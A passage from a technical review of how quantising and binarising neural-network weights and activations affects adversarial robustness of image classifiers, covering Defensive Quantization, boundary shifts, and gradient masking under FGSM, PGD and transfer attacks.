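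This gives a margin guarantee for networks with rounded activations, whose scores jump and so have no finite Lipschitz constant. Let $g(x)$ be the full-precision gap between the scores of the predicted class and a rival, let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of that gap, and let $E$ now bound how much rounding can change the gap. The prediction can't switch to the rival if the input changes by less than $(g(x)-E)/L$. Without rounding, the guarantee would be $g(x)/L$. Rounding can therefore only weaken this guarantee, although the true margin may still grow.

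Random errors grow much more slowly than this worst case. In *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, Tarawneh (2026) added random noise to every weight matrix and activation, in proportion to its typical size, and measured the effect on the output. In plain networks the effect grew roughly with the square root of the depth, because the squares of independent errors add up. In residual networks, where each block adds its output to its input, scaling the blocks' outputs by one over the square root of the depth removed the growth.

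Tarawneh also found that the gap between the two highest scores affected a network's tolerance to noise much less than the theory predicted. This counts against the idea that networks with wide logit margins are easier to round. Because the noise was random, the result is only weak evidence about attacks.

### Defensive Quantization

The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, Defensive Quantization, tries to keep perturbations small enough for rounding to remove. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no layer can lengthen a perturbation. For $\ell_2$ changes, this means limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which would take too long to compute at every training step. They instead push each weight matrix $W_l$ towards orthogonality by adding a penalty to the training loss:

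$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \|W_l^\top W_l - I\|^2 .$$

Each layer's term is smallest when all its singular values equal 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Residual blocks need a further change, because adding a block's output to its input can double a perturbation even if the block doesn't lengthen it. Lin and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, which removes this source of growth. They then train the network with rounded activations, using the straight-through estimator for the gradients.

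The penalty encourages small Lipschitz constants but doesn't guarantee them. For a convolutional layer, it treats the kernel as a flat matrix and ignores the overlap between the image patches the layer applies it to. A 3×3 kernel with 1/3 in every entry has length 1, so it incurs no penalty, yet it triples any change that is uniform across the image. Penalising the matrix for the full convolution is difficult because it is so large. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes a robust object detector, calls constraining that matrix directly intractable and instead builds kernels that are orthogonal by construction. Batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each convolution, can also enlarge perturbations.

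The main test used a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. The table gives accuracy under attack:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 39.3% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 43.2% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

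Without the penalty, rounding to 5 bits lowers accuracy under attack by nine percentage points, but lowers clean accuracy only from 94.8% at full precision to 94.7%. Clean accuracy falls to 84.9% at 2 bits and 42.0% at 1 bit, so part of the loss under attack at those precisions arises because the classifier is worse even on clean images.

Most of the improvement over the ordinary full-precision network comes from the penalty. At the strongest setting in the table, it raises the full-precision network's accuracy under attack by 9.8 points without rounding, although the averaging in the residual blocks may contribute. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) offers some support from a different setup. It compares two fully connected networks with similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, also without rounding, and finds that larger $\ell_2$ changes were needed to fool the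 one with a constrained Lipschitz constant.

Rounding adds much less. Lin and colleagues report a "quantize gain" of 2.7 points at the strongest setting, but this compares the full-precision network with the best of the five bit widths. The average gain over all five is 1.8 points. At the middle setting the average gain is zero, and at the weakest setting the average is 1.1 points below full precision. The table gives no spread between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

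The penalty also makes quantised networks easier to train. Even at its weakest, it raises the clean accuracy of the 1-bit network from 42.0% to 95.2%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a narrower range of activations, fewer of which reach the cap. Lowering the cap from 6 to 1 reduced the clean accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet by 0.9 points without the penalty, but did not reduce it with the penalty. Some of the large gains for quantised networks under attack may therefore come from easier training rather than from stopping the growth of perturbations.

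### Results under PGD and transfer attacks

FGSM takes only one step, so its results may overstate the improvement. Lin and colleagues also tested PGD and transfer attacks, in which they computed adversarial examples on a separately trained VGG-16. For these tests they used 1-bit activations and a penalty strength of 0.002. The table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed from the ordinary full-precision network to the one with Defensive Quantization:

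| Attack | Limit 2/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59% → 68% | 39% → 53% | 29% → 42% |
| PGD | 56% → 62% | 1% → 4% | 0% → 0% |
| FGSM, transferred | 88% → 84% | 63% → 59% | 36% → 40% |
| PGD, transferred | 90% → 87% | 64% → 50% | 42% → 27% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, the gain of 14 points under FGSM shrinks to three points under PGD, and 96% of the images still have an adversarial example within the limit. The gain of six points at 2/255 is more encouraging, but PGD took only two steps at that limit, according to the paper's formula.

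Defensive Quantization lowered accuracy in five of the six transfer tests on CIFAR-10, by as much as 15 points, although Lin and colleagues state that it consistently improves robustness to transfer attacks. On SVHN it raised accuracy by at most 2 points on transferred examples, and from 5% to 10% under direct PGD at 8/255. None of these tests includes a full-precision network with the penalty, so we can't tell from them whether rounding itself helps against PGD.

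### Studies that find the opposite

Not all experiments support the finding that ordinary activation rounding harms robustness. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with 2 to 4 bits for both weights and activations. Under FGSM with a limit close to 8/255, these networks reached 17% to 19% accuracy, slightly better than the full-precision network's 12%. The paper criticises Lin and colleagues for using only FGSM, which is accurate for their comparison across bit widths.

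Rounding made little difference under the stronger attacks. Under an iterative version of FGSM, accuracy was 6% with 2 or 4 bits and 11% with 3 bits, against 7% at full precision. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, fooled all of these networks on every image. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average $\ell_2$ change of 0.58 at full precision and between 0.55 and 0.60 with rounding. This last result is the closest to a direct measurement of the input margin, and it shows no sign that rounding changed the margin.

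The size of the attack explains part of the disagreement. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, rounding either the activations or the weights and keeping the other at full precision. Under twenty-step PGD at 1/255, 2-bit activations raised accuracy by 33.5 points and 2-bit weights by only 7.3. At 8/255, no network trained only on ordinary images kept more than 0.02% accuracy, at any bit width. Both results fit the threshold of 3/255 that Lin and colleagues measured, since the first attack is below it and the second is above it.

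The gain at 1/255 is large enough to be interesting, but rounding activations can also make PGD less effective. Li and colleagues included AutoAttack to guard against this and describe it as a black-box attack. However, three of its four component attacks use gradients, so only Square Attack provides a check that doesn't depend on them.

In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that ImageNet networks quantised to fewer bits generally resisted attacks better but coped worse with natural corruptions such as blur and noise. They tested three quantisation methods on four architectures, with attacks that included PGD and AutoAttack. This pattern might arise because rounding removes the small changes made by an attack but enlarges the bigger changes made by a corruption. It could also arise if misleading gradients weakened the attacks.

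Lin and colleagues re-tested the defence from *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which rounds activations after a tanh function. With 2-bit activations and adversarial training, its accuracy under PGD was 71.0%, against 50.5% for a full-precision network. But on transferred examples its accuracy fell to 61.6%, below the full-precision network's 65.6%. Transfer attacks are normally weaker than direct ones, so the direct attack had probably missed some adversarial examples. With ReLU6 instead of tanh, 2-bit rounding gave no benefit, and accuracy under PGD was 48.9%.

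Researchers still propose defences of this kind. *QCLR* (2026) adds quantisation to networks that recognise human actions from skeleton movements. The paper notes that gradient-based attacks can't be applied directly to the rounding steps, and its tests include BASAR, an attack that needs no gradients. BASAR always succeeds eventually, so the paper compares how far the attack has to move the joints. That distance is closer to an input margin than accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit is.

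## Quantised weights: how the decision boundary moves, and what retraining changes

Rounding a network's weights while keeping its activations at full precision shifts the decision boundary slightly, but adds no rounding steps that could absorb a small change to the input. Rounding to the nearest grid value does not depend on where the data lie, so it has no built-in tendency to move the boundary away from the data.

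For example, rounding a linear classifier's weights from $(0.26, 0.34)$ to the nearest 0.1 gives $(0.3, 0.3)$, which rotates the decision boundary. The $\ell_2$ margin of the input $(1, 0)$ grows from 0.61 to 0.71, and that of $(0, 1)$ shrinks from 0.79 to 0.71.

### How far the boundary moves

Let $g(x)$ be the score of class $a$ minus the score of class $b$, and $g_Q(x)$ the same difference after rounding. The boundary between the classes is where the difference is zero. Kiseleva estimates how far rounding moves it near an input $x$ by

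$$d^Q(x) \approx -\frac{g_Q(x)-g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2}.$$

If $g$ increases towards class $a$ by 4 per unit of distance, and rounding raises $g$ by 0.2, the boundary moves 0.05 into the region of class $b$. Nearby inputs of class $a$ gain 0.05 of margin, and nearby inputs of class $b$ lose the same amount. Where $g$ changes by only 0.5 per unit, the same rounding error moves the boundary by 0.4, so the boundary is least stable where $g$ changes slowly.

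The formula assumes that rounding does not change the gradient of $g$. Kiseleva therefore also compares the gradient's direction before and after rounding, since a boundary can rotate without changing any nearby prediction.

If rounding changes every score by at most $\eta$, the logit margin can fall by at most $2\eta$, as with any compression, so an input with a logit margin above $2\eta$ keeps its label. With $\eta = 0.3$, an input with a margin of 0.7 keeps its label. An input with a margin of 0.5 may flip, but only if the errors favour the rival class. *When Bits Break Recourse* proves the same condition for inputs that someone has altered to obtain a particular prediction.

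Experiments support the idea that inputs with small margins are the ones at risk. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, converted eight networks to 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers and looked for inputs that the original and converted networks classified differently. The gap between the two highest class probabilities predicted these differences better than the other uncertainty measures they tried. It scored between 0.63 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

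*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reports that quantisation does more damage on heavily corrupted images than on clean ones, where "damage" means images that the network classifies correctly at full precision but wrongly after quantisation. The share of such images was 2.7 percentage points higher on corrupted images with 8-bit weights and activations, and 19.5 points higher with 3-bit ones. Corruption

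 reduced the full-precision image transformer's logit margin from 3.78 to 2.05, but the rounding error didn't shrink with it.

### Agreement with the original network

Kiseleva's study, a single-author preprint from July 2026, measures these movements directly. The simplest experiment rounds the weights of a network with one hidden layer that classifies small images of digits. The table uses Kiseleva's first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, described earlier, and gives the value that 10% of test images fall below:

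| Weights | Accuracy | Changed labels | Estimated distance to the boundary, 10th percentile | Median boundary shift | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 97.6% | – | 0.181 | – | – |
| 8 bits | 97.6% | 0% | 0.180 | 0.002 | 0.428 |
| 4 bits | 97.3% | 0.2% | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.970 |
| 3 bits | 96.4% | 2.2% | 0.131 | 0.089 | 0.985 |
| 2 bits | 87.8% | 11.3% | 0.045 | 0.195 | 0.986 |

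The last column gives the Jaccard distance between two maps of the decision boundary. Kiseleva took a two-dimensional slice through the input space, divided it into a grid, and marked every cell whose corners had different predicted labels. The distance is the share of marked cells that appear in only one of the two maps. At 8 bits it was 0.428, although every test image kept its label.

That Jaccard distance makes the change look larger than it is. Because a boundary is a thin line of cells, moving a straight one sideways by a single cell gives the maximum distance of 1. At 8 bits, only 0.56% of the points on the grid had changed label. The Jaccard distance also doesn't measure direction, so it would be just as high if every boundary had moved away from the data.

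The estimated distance is more relevant to robustness. It barely changes at 8 bits, rises by about 2% at 4 bits, and then drops sharply as rounding gets coarser. One would expect this if moderate rounding shifted boundaries in both directions and coarse rounding damaged the classifier. However, Kiseleva did not run an attack to check the estimate.

On CIFAR-10, Kiseleva rounded the weights of a small residual network to 6 bits and averaged the results over three training runs. Accuracy fell by 0.0029 from 0.70, but 5.3% of the predictions changed. Among the fifth of images closest to the boundary, as judged by the gap between their top two scores, 24.5% of predictions changed, accounting for about nine in ten of all the changes.

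About one prediction in nineteen changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.29 percentage points because the images that went from wrong to right nearly offset those that went from right to wrong. The boundary evidently moved towards some images and away from others in nearly equal measure.

All these figures measure agreement with the original network, not robust accuracy. Agreement matters to an engineer who has already tested the original and wants the compressed network to behave the same way. But two networks can agree on every test image while one has much narrower margins, and networks that disagree on many images can have equally wide margins.

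### Rounding during training as noise

Quantisation-aware training is more promising than rounding alone, because the network can adapt to the rounding. Several papers suggest that rounding during training works like random noise. *QReg* (2022) draws on an older argument that adding noise to the weights during training pushes a network towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss.

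The argument is easy to make precise if the rounding errors behave like independent noise, spread evenly over one step of size $s$. Each error then has variance $s^2/12$, and the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+e)] \approx L(w) + \frac{s^2}{24}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}.$$

The second term penalises curvature. Removing one bit roughly doubles the quantisation step, so it makes this penalty about four times as strong. Treating rounding error as noise favours the theory, because real rounding gives the same weight the same error every time, whereas noise would differ at every training step.

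The conjecture about margins goes one step further. If the scores have to survive errors in the weights, training should favour large gaps between them, and inputs might then end up farther from the boundary. For a linear classifier this is partly right. Changing the label of $x$ by altering the weights takes a change of length at least $|w^\top x|/\|x\|_2$. As a share of the length of $w$, this is

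$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|_2\,\|x\|_2} = \frac{d_2(x)}{\|x\|_2},$$

which is the $\ell_2$ input margin divided by the length of the input. A classifier that tolerates larger relative errors in its weights, whatever their direction, therefore has wider margins.

Rounding errors aren't chosen to do damage, though. 4-bit rounding can produce an error about 10% as long as the weight vector. A random error of that size typically shifts the score of a CIFAR-10 image by only $0.1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.2%, of $\|w\|_2\|x\|_2$. An input margin of 0.2% of the image's length is enough to keep that shift from changing the classification. In the DeepFool test described earlier, the changes needed to alter an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's classifications averaged 2.3%. The comparison is rough because errors can build up over the layers of a deep network, but it suggests that rounding noise creates little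 pressure to widen the margin.

Some evidence supports the claim about flat minima. *QGen* (2024) reports that quantisation can lead networks to flatter minima and that quantised networks generalise better to distorted images. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with a loss curve on which a flat region has a higher loss than a sharp one at full precision but is less affected by rounding. However, *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025) adds noise to the activations to flatten the loss because quantisation-aware training was unstable on its own, so rounding evidently doesn't always lead to a flat minimum without help.

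*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compares quantisation with Gaussian noise added during training. Training with the noise raised networks' tolerance to noise during use from 0.15–0.49 to 2.6–3.0 on the paper's own scale, and adding quantisation brought no further gain. Without the added noise, LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 was more tolerant with 8 bits than with 4. If coarser rounding acted as stronger noise, one would expect the 4-bit network to be more tolerant. None of this work on flatness and noise measures the distance from an input to the decision boundary.

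### Attempts to measure the margin

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, give a geometric reason to expect wider margins. Weights with few bits can only place boundaries in a limited number of positions, so the regions between them should be larger. They model each region as a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to many dimensions, whose edges have length $\sqrt{n}\,2^{-q}$ for $n$ inputs and $q$-bit weights. If the data are spread evenly inside these regions, the average distance to the boundary is

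$$\bar\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{2^{\,q+1/2}\,n^{3/2}},$$

which doubles with every bit removed.

The model describes the finest division of the input space that the weights allow, but a trained network need not divide it that finely. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the formula gives an average distance of about 0.00002 with 1-bit weights and about $10^{-14}$ with 32-bit weights. The average distances DeepFool found for the small MNIST networks of Guo and colleagues were above 1. Gorsline and colleagues call their assumptions very conservative and suggest that several may need revising.

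They also trained networks with 100 hidden neurons, rounding the weights to between 1 and 10 bits in the forward pass. They attacked these networks with FGSM at strengths from 0 to 0.5 and averaged the results over five runs. On MNIST, more bits gave higher accuracy against attacks weaker than about 0.01, and fewer bits gave higher accuracy against stronger ones. One-bit weights did best against strong attacks and still gave clean accuracy above 90%. On two interleaved spirals, which require an intricate boundary, using very few bits reduced clean accuracy almost to chance.

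This pattern fits the idea that coarse weights produce simpler boundaries farther from the data. But FGSM is a weak attack, and Gorsline and colleagues suggest that gradient masking may explain why ReLU networks did best. They also trained a separate network from scratch for each bit width, so the experiment doesn't show how quantising a trained network moves its boundary.

The clearest evidence of wider margins seems to come from *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024). Costa and Pinto rounded the weights and activations of three small networks after training and tested them with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. The attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance to the adversarial examples was 0.19 at full precision, 0.21 with 16 bits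 and 1.38 with 8 bits. On photographs of diseased coffee plants, it rose from 7.15 at full precision to 25.56 with 8 bits. Costa and Pinto conclude that the data lie farther from the boundary at lower precision.

Another result in the same paper contradicts this. AutoAttack images generated on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network cut the 8-bit version's accuracy to 9.8%, even though the changes had an average length of only 0.17. Most images therefore had an adversarial example far closer than 1.38, which the Boundary Attack had failed to find. The coffee network shows the same discrepancy. Transferred changes with an average length of 2.87 reduced its accuracy to 9.5%.

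Costa and Pinto's other argument for a wider margin is that the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network had 78.4% accuracy on adversarial examples that DeepFool made for the full-precision network. However, DeepFool changed each pixel value by only about 0.001 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half a step in an 8-bit image. Costa and Pinto converted the examples to 8 bits before using them, which would have erased many of the changes whether or not the boundary had moved.

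The Carlini–Wagner result of Bernhard and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest thing to a measurement of the input margin for networks trained with rounding, and it showed almost no change. However, they compared separately trained networks and rounded the activations as well as the weights. None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of quantisation-aware training, which would require measuring the margins of a single network, retraining one copy with rounding and another without it for equally long, and measuring again.

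### What retraining does to a margin that is already wide

Li and colleagues come closest to that design, although they measured robust accuracy instead of margins. They argue that studies of quantisation disagree because they start from different networks and retrain them differently. To test this, they quantised ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 in several ways, rounding both weights and activations, and attacked every version with PGD at 8/255. The table shows what happened to a network that had already gone through adversarial training. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD:

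| Treatment | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding only | 76.2% / 47.8% | 77.0% / 47.7% | 77.0% / 46.6% | 77.1% / 46.4% |
| Retraining on ordinary images | 89.0% / 0.1% | 90.3% / 0.1% | 90.5% / 0.0% | 90.9% / 0.0% |
| Retraining on adversarial images | 76.2% / 48.5% | 77.6% / 47.6% | 77.4% / 47.4% | 77.5% / 46.3% |

Rounding alone left robust accuracy almost unchanged down to 4 bits. Li and colleagues write that robust accuracy falls as the number of bits falls, but their figures rise slightly, from 46.4% at full precision to 47.8% at 4 bits. At 2 bits the rounded network didn't work at all.

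Sixty epochs of retraining on ordinary images removed almost all of the robustness and raised clean accuracy by about 12 to 14 points. The full-precision copy in the last column, a control that most pruning studies lack, lost its robustness in the same way, so the retraining data caused the loss rather than the rounding. If rounding widens margins during training, the effect was far too weak to preserve a margin that the network already had.

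Rounding the weights to 2 bits during training produced the 7.3-point gain at 1/255 described earlier. This is probably the best evidence that coarse weights can slightly widen margins in networks that never had adversarial training. Rounding weights leaves the activations continuous, so it is less likely than rounding activations to mislead a gradient attack. However, the result comes from one architecture, and 1/255 is only an eighth of the usual perturbation limit.

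Retraining can also move the boundary a long way without any measured gain in robustness to attacks. In a CIFAR-10 test by Kiseleva with a smaller training set, rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 11.8% of predictions. Quantisation-aware training at 4 bits changed 16.7%, even though its loss penalised departures from the original network's scores. Some of the difference arose because this training also rounded the activations. Hu and colleagues found fewer disagreements with quantisation-aware training than with the other training methods they tried, but they compared each trained network with its own rounded version, not with an earlier network. When they retrained on the inputs that had caused disagreements, new disagreements replaced the old ones.

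Coarser rounding may also harm adversarially trained networks more than Li and colleagues' 4-bit results suggest. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) reports that weight quantisation hurts such networks more than ordinary ones, and that choosing the quantisation settings carefully can recover much of the loss. Its comparison includes uniform 3-bit rounding.

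A study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness* (Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik, 2025), applied quantisation, pruning and clustering, in which groups of weights share a value, both separately and together. It trained and tested the networks on FGSM and PGD examples. Here too, compression generally reduced robustness, although some techniques could help against small perturbations. Combining techniques did no more harm than using one alone.

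### Training for larger gaps between scores

The effect of larger margins on quantised networks is clearer than the effect of quantisation on margins. In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) trained quantised networks to have larger logit margins and tested whether they then tolerated random bit flips in their weights. Such flips occur in memory run at low voltage to save energy. A single flip can move a 4-bit weight by up to eight of its sixteen levels.

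Their method changes the usual cross-entropy loss in two ways. It passes each score $y_k$ through a smooth limit, $\tilde y_k = L\tanh(y_k/L)$ with $L=100$, and subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from the score of the correct class $i$:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp(\tilde y_i-m)}{\exp(\tilde y_i-m)+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(\tilde y_j)}.$$

With $m = 32$, a correct score that exceeds the only other close score by 32 gives the same loss as a tie in ordinary training, so the network has to widen the gap. The limit stops it from doing this merely by scaling up all the scores.

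Yayla and Kumar used quantisation-aware training throughout and flipped bits only during testing. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the new loss raised the accuracy of a 4-bit network by 15.3 points when each bit had a 1% chance of flipping. On FashionMNIST and SVHN, the average logit margin was about twenty times larger than with ordinary training. It was about three times larger on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, where the networks also tolerated fewer errors. The benefit was smaller with 8-bit weights.

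Some of the twentyfold increase may come from the scale of the scores, since the limit of 100 allows them to grow. The gain in accuracy can't come from scale alone, because larger scores also magnify the effect of a flipped bit. The gaps must have grown relative to the errors, as the $2\eta$ condition requires. Tarawneh's tests with random noise showed a much weaker link between the gap and tolerance, but the networks in those tests weren't trained to widen the gap.

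These experiments make it plausible that a network that quantises well had large logit margins before quantisation. They don't connect those margins to adversarial robustness, because Yayla and Kumar altered the weights but not the images, and the new loss doesn't limit how sensitive the scores are to the input.

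## False robustness from masked gradients, and attacks transferred between models

Large score gaps can make a network look robust by stopping gradient attacks from working. The best-known case is the binarised network. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) claimed that such networks resist some attacks better than full-precision networks and do about as well against the rest. But they suspected gradient masking, and their results support this.

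They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and binarised the weights and activations of the hidden layers. In one size of network that they examined, binarisation made the scores about four times larger. They therefore trained another version that multiplied the hidden activations by a small learned factor, which brought the scores back to the usual size. The table gives results for the largest networks under FGSM with a limit of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For the transfer attack, they computed the adversarial examples on a separate substitute network:

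| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM transferred from the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 17% | 73% |
| Binarised | 97.7% | 78% | 39% |
| Binarised, with scaling factor | 98.8% | 16% | 54% |

The binarised network kept 78% accuracy against attacks computed from its own gradients, but only 39% against attacks computed from another network's. Since transfer attacks are normally weaker, the direct attack must have missed many adversarial examples. The scaling factor removed the apparent advantage, although the network was still binarised. Under the transfer attack, both binarised networks did worse than the full-precision one.

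### How large scores hide the gradient

FGSM and PGD usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The network first converts its scores $g_j$ into probabilities $p_j$ with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{g_j}$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is then

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j (p_j - y_j)\,\nabla_x g_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The factors $p_j - y_j$ are called the error signal. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, every factor is close to zero and so is the gradient.

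Suppose there are ten classes and the correct score exceeds each of the others by 40. The correct class's probability then falls short of 1 by about $9e^{-40}$, or $4\times10^{-17}$. Dividing all the scores by ten reduces the gap to 4 and raises the shortfall to 0.14, without moving the decision boundary.

FGSM and the $\ell_\infty$ version of PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would be as useful as a large one. But computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, where a probability of $1-4\times10^{-17}$ rounds to 1. The correct class's error signal then becomes exactly zero, and the attack no longer acts to lower that class's score. If the correct class's score exceeds all the others by more than about 100, the other classes' error signals also round to zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

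Galloway and colleagues compared this with defensive distillation, an earlier defence that also produced very large scores. Attackers defeated distillation by rescaling the scores or by transferring adversarial examples from another network.

### Restoring the gradient

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, turned this observation into a test. They multiplied all the scores by a positive constant $\beta$ before computing the loss, and otherwise ran PGD as usual. In one version, they used 100 test images to find the $\beta$ that made the average sensitivity of the scores to the input equal to 1, then reduced it if the correct class's probability was still above 0.99. In the other, they chose a separate $\beta$ for each image, the one at which the gradient responded most strongly to small changes in the input.

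The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. The last column gives the better of the two rescaled attacks:

| Network | Binarised parts | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD, 20 random starts | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
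| VGG-16 | None | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

Rescaling does not change a network's decisions, so the adversarial examples it revealed already existed. At this limit, none of the binarised networks had real robustness.

Gradient measurements partly confirm the explanation. In the ResNet-18 with binary weights, many gradient entries were exactly zero before rescaling. The average number of zeros is what one would expect if about a fifth of the images had no gradient at all. After rescaling, almost every entry was nonzero.

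In the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, rescaling improved the attack even though nearly every gradient entry was already nonzero. A likely reason is that rescaling also changes the gradient's direction. If one competing class's score is 10 higher than another's, its probability is about 22,000 times larger, so the second class has almost no effect on the gradient. Dividing the scores by ten reduces that ratio to 2.7, so both classes influence the attack.

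The right constant depends on the network. Gupta and Ajanthan also tested adversarially trained networks, whose scores were not saturated. Multiplying these scores by 0.1 weakened the attack, and the full-precision network's accuracy under PGD rose from 48.7% to 61.3%. With such small scores, the probabilities are nearly equal, so the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes instead of concentrating on the nearest one.

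With better constants, the strongest attacks reduced accuracy to 47.2% for the adversarially trained full-precision network and to between 39.3% and 42.1% for three versions with binary weights. Accuracy under ordinary PGD was less than two points higher, so gradient masking had only a small effect here. Binarisation reduced robust accuracy by five to eight points.

Rescaling the scores can also matter for uncompressed networks. Under FGSM, it lowered the accuracy of a full-precision ResNet-50 from 21.6% to 5.7%. That 15.9-point drop is more than four times the 3.68-point gain that Jordao and Pedrini reported for a pruned ResNet56. Retraining a pruned network can enlarge its scores, so a small gain under FGSM may come from weaker gradients. Rerunning FGSM with rescaled scores would test this with little compute.

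The CLEVER scores that Guo and colleagues reported for pruned networks have the same weakness. Gupta and Ajanthan found that rescaling lowered the CLEVER score of their ResNet-18 with binary weights from 0.86 to 0.35. When the activations were also binary, rescaling by a badly chosen constant raised the score from 0.72 to 3.16. Rescaling did not change the input margins in either case.

### When binary weights do not mask the gradient

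Binary weights do not always cause masking. Gupta and Ajanthan binarised every layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, but this works poorly on ImageNet, where researchers usually keep the first and last layers at full precision and add scaling factors to the others. Gupta and Ajanthan found no masking in networks of this kind, and ordinary PGD fooled these networks on every image.

This may explain why Bernhard and colleagues, who also kept the first and last layers at full precision, found no masking with binary weights on CIFAR-10. With full-precision activations, their binary-weight network had 11% accuracy under FGSM and 7% under its iterative version, almost the same as the full-precision network's 12% and 7%. The two networks' scores also varied by almost the same amount, so the binary-weight network showed no sign of the enlarged scores Galloway and colleagues observed.

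### Rounded activations and misleading gradients

Binarising the activations creates a separate problem that rescaling the scores doesn't fix. The attacker has to replace the binary activations with a smooth function in the backward pass, as with the straight-through estimate, so the attack follows the gradient of a slightly different network.

In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) varied a single input of a small binarised network and plotted its two output scores, then did the same for its smooth substitute. The two plots looked quite different, so the substitute's slope was a poor guide to which change would help the attacker.

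They avoided gradients by writing the attack as an integer program. Each hidden neuron becomes a variable with two possible values, linear constraints reproduce the network's calculations, and a solver looks for the allowed change to the image that most favours a chosen wrong class. For small problems this gives the best possible attack. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons and changes limited to 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds per image. Doubling the width raised this to 777 seconds.

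For larger networks, they developed a faster approximation called IProp. It first picks values for a few neurons in the last hidden layer that would favour the wrong class. It then works backwards one layer at a time, searching for activations that would produce those values, until it reaches the pixels. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, IProp fooled almost all the networks they tested more often than iterated FGSM did.

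Gupta and Ajanthan later compared IProp with rescaled PGD on a binarised MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. Rescaled PGD changed more predictions at every limit they tried. At least in that network, the smooth substitute gave useful directions once the scores were suitably scaled.

Attacks that use no gradients can fail for a similar reason. Bernhard and colleagues tested ZOO, which estimates the gradient by comparing the network's outputs when one pixel is made slightly brighter and slightly darker. The estimated slope is zero if neither change moves an activation across a rounding threshold, and can be enormous if one does. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ZOO was 0% at full precision, but 56% with 1-bit weights and activations, and 73% to 83% with 2 to 4 bits. When only the weights were rounded, ZOO fooled the network on every image at all four bit widths.

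The high figures did not reflect real robustness, because SPSA fooled the same 2-bit to 4-bit networks on every image. SPSA estimates the slope from many random changes to the whole image, which Bernhard and colleagues suggest works better on a jagged function. On the 1-bit network, accuracy was 66% under iterated FGSM, 16% under SPSA and 11% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

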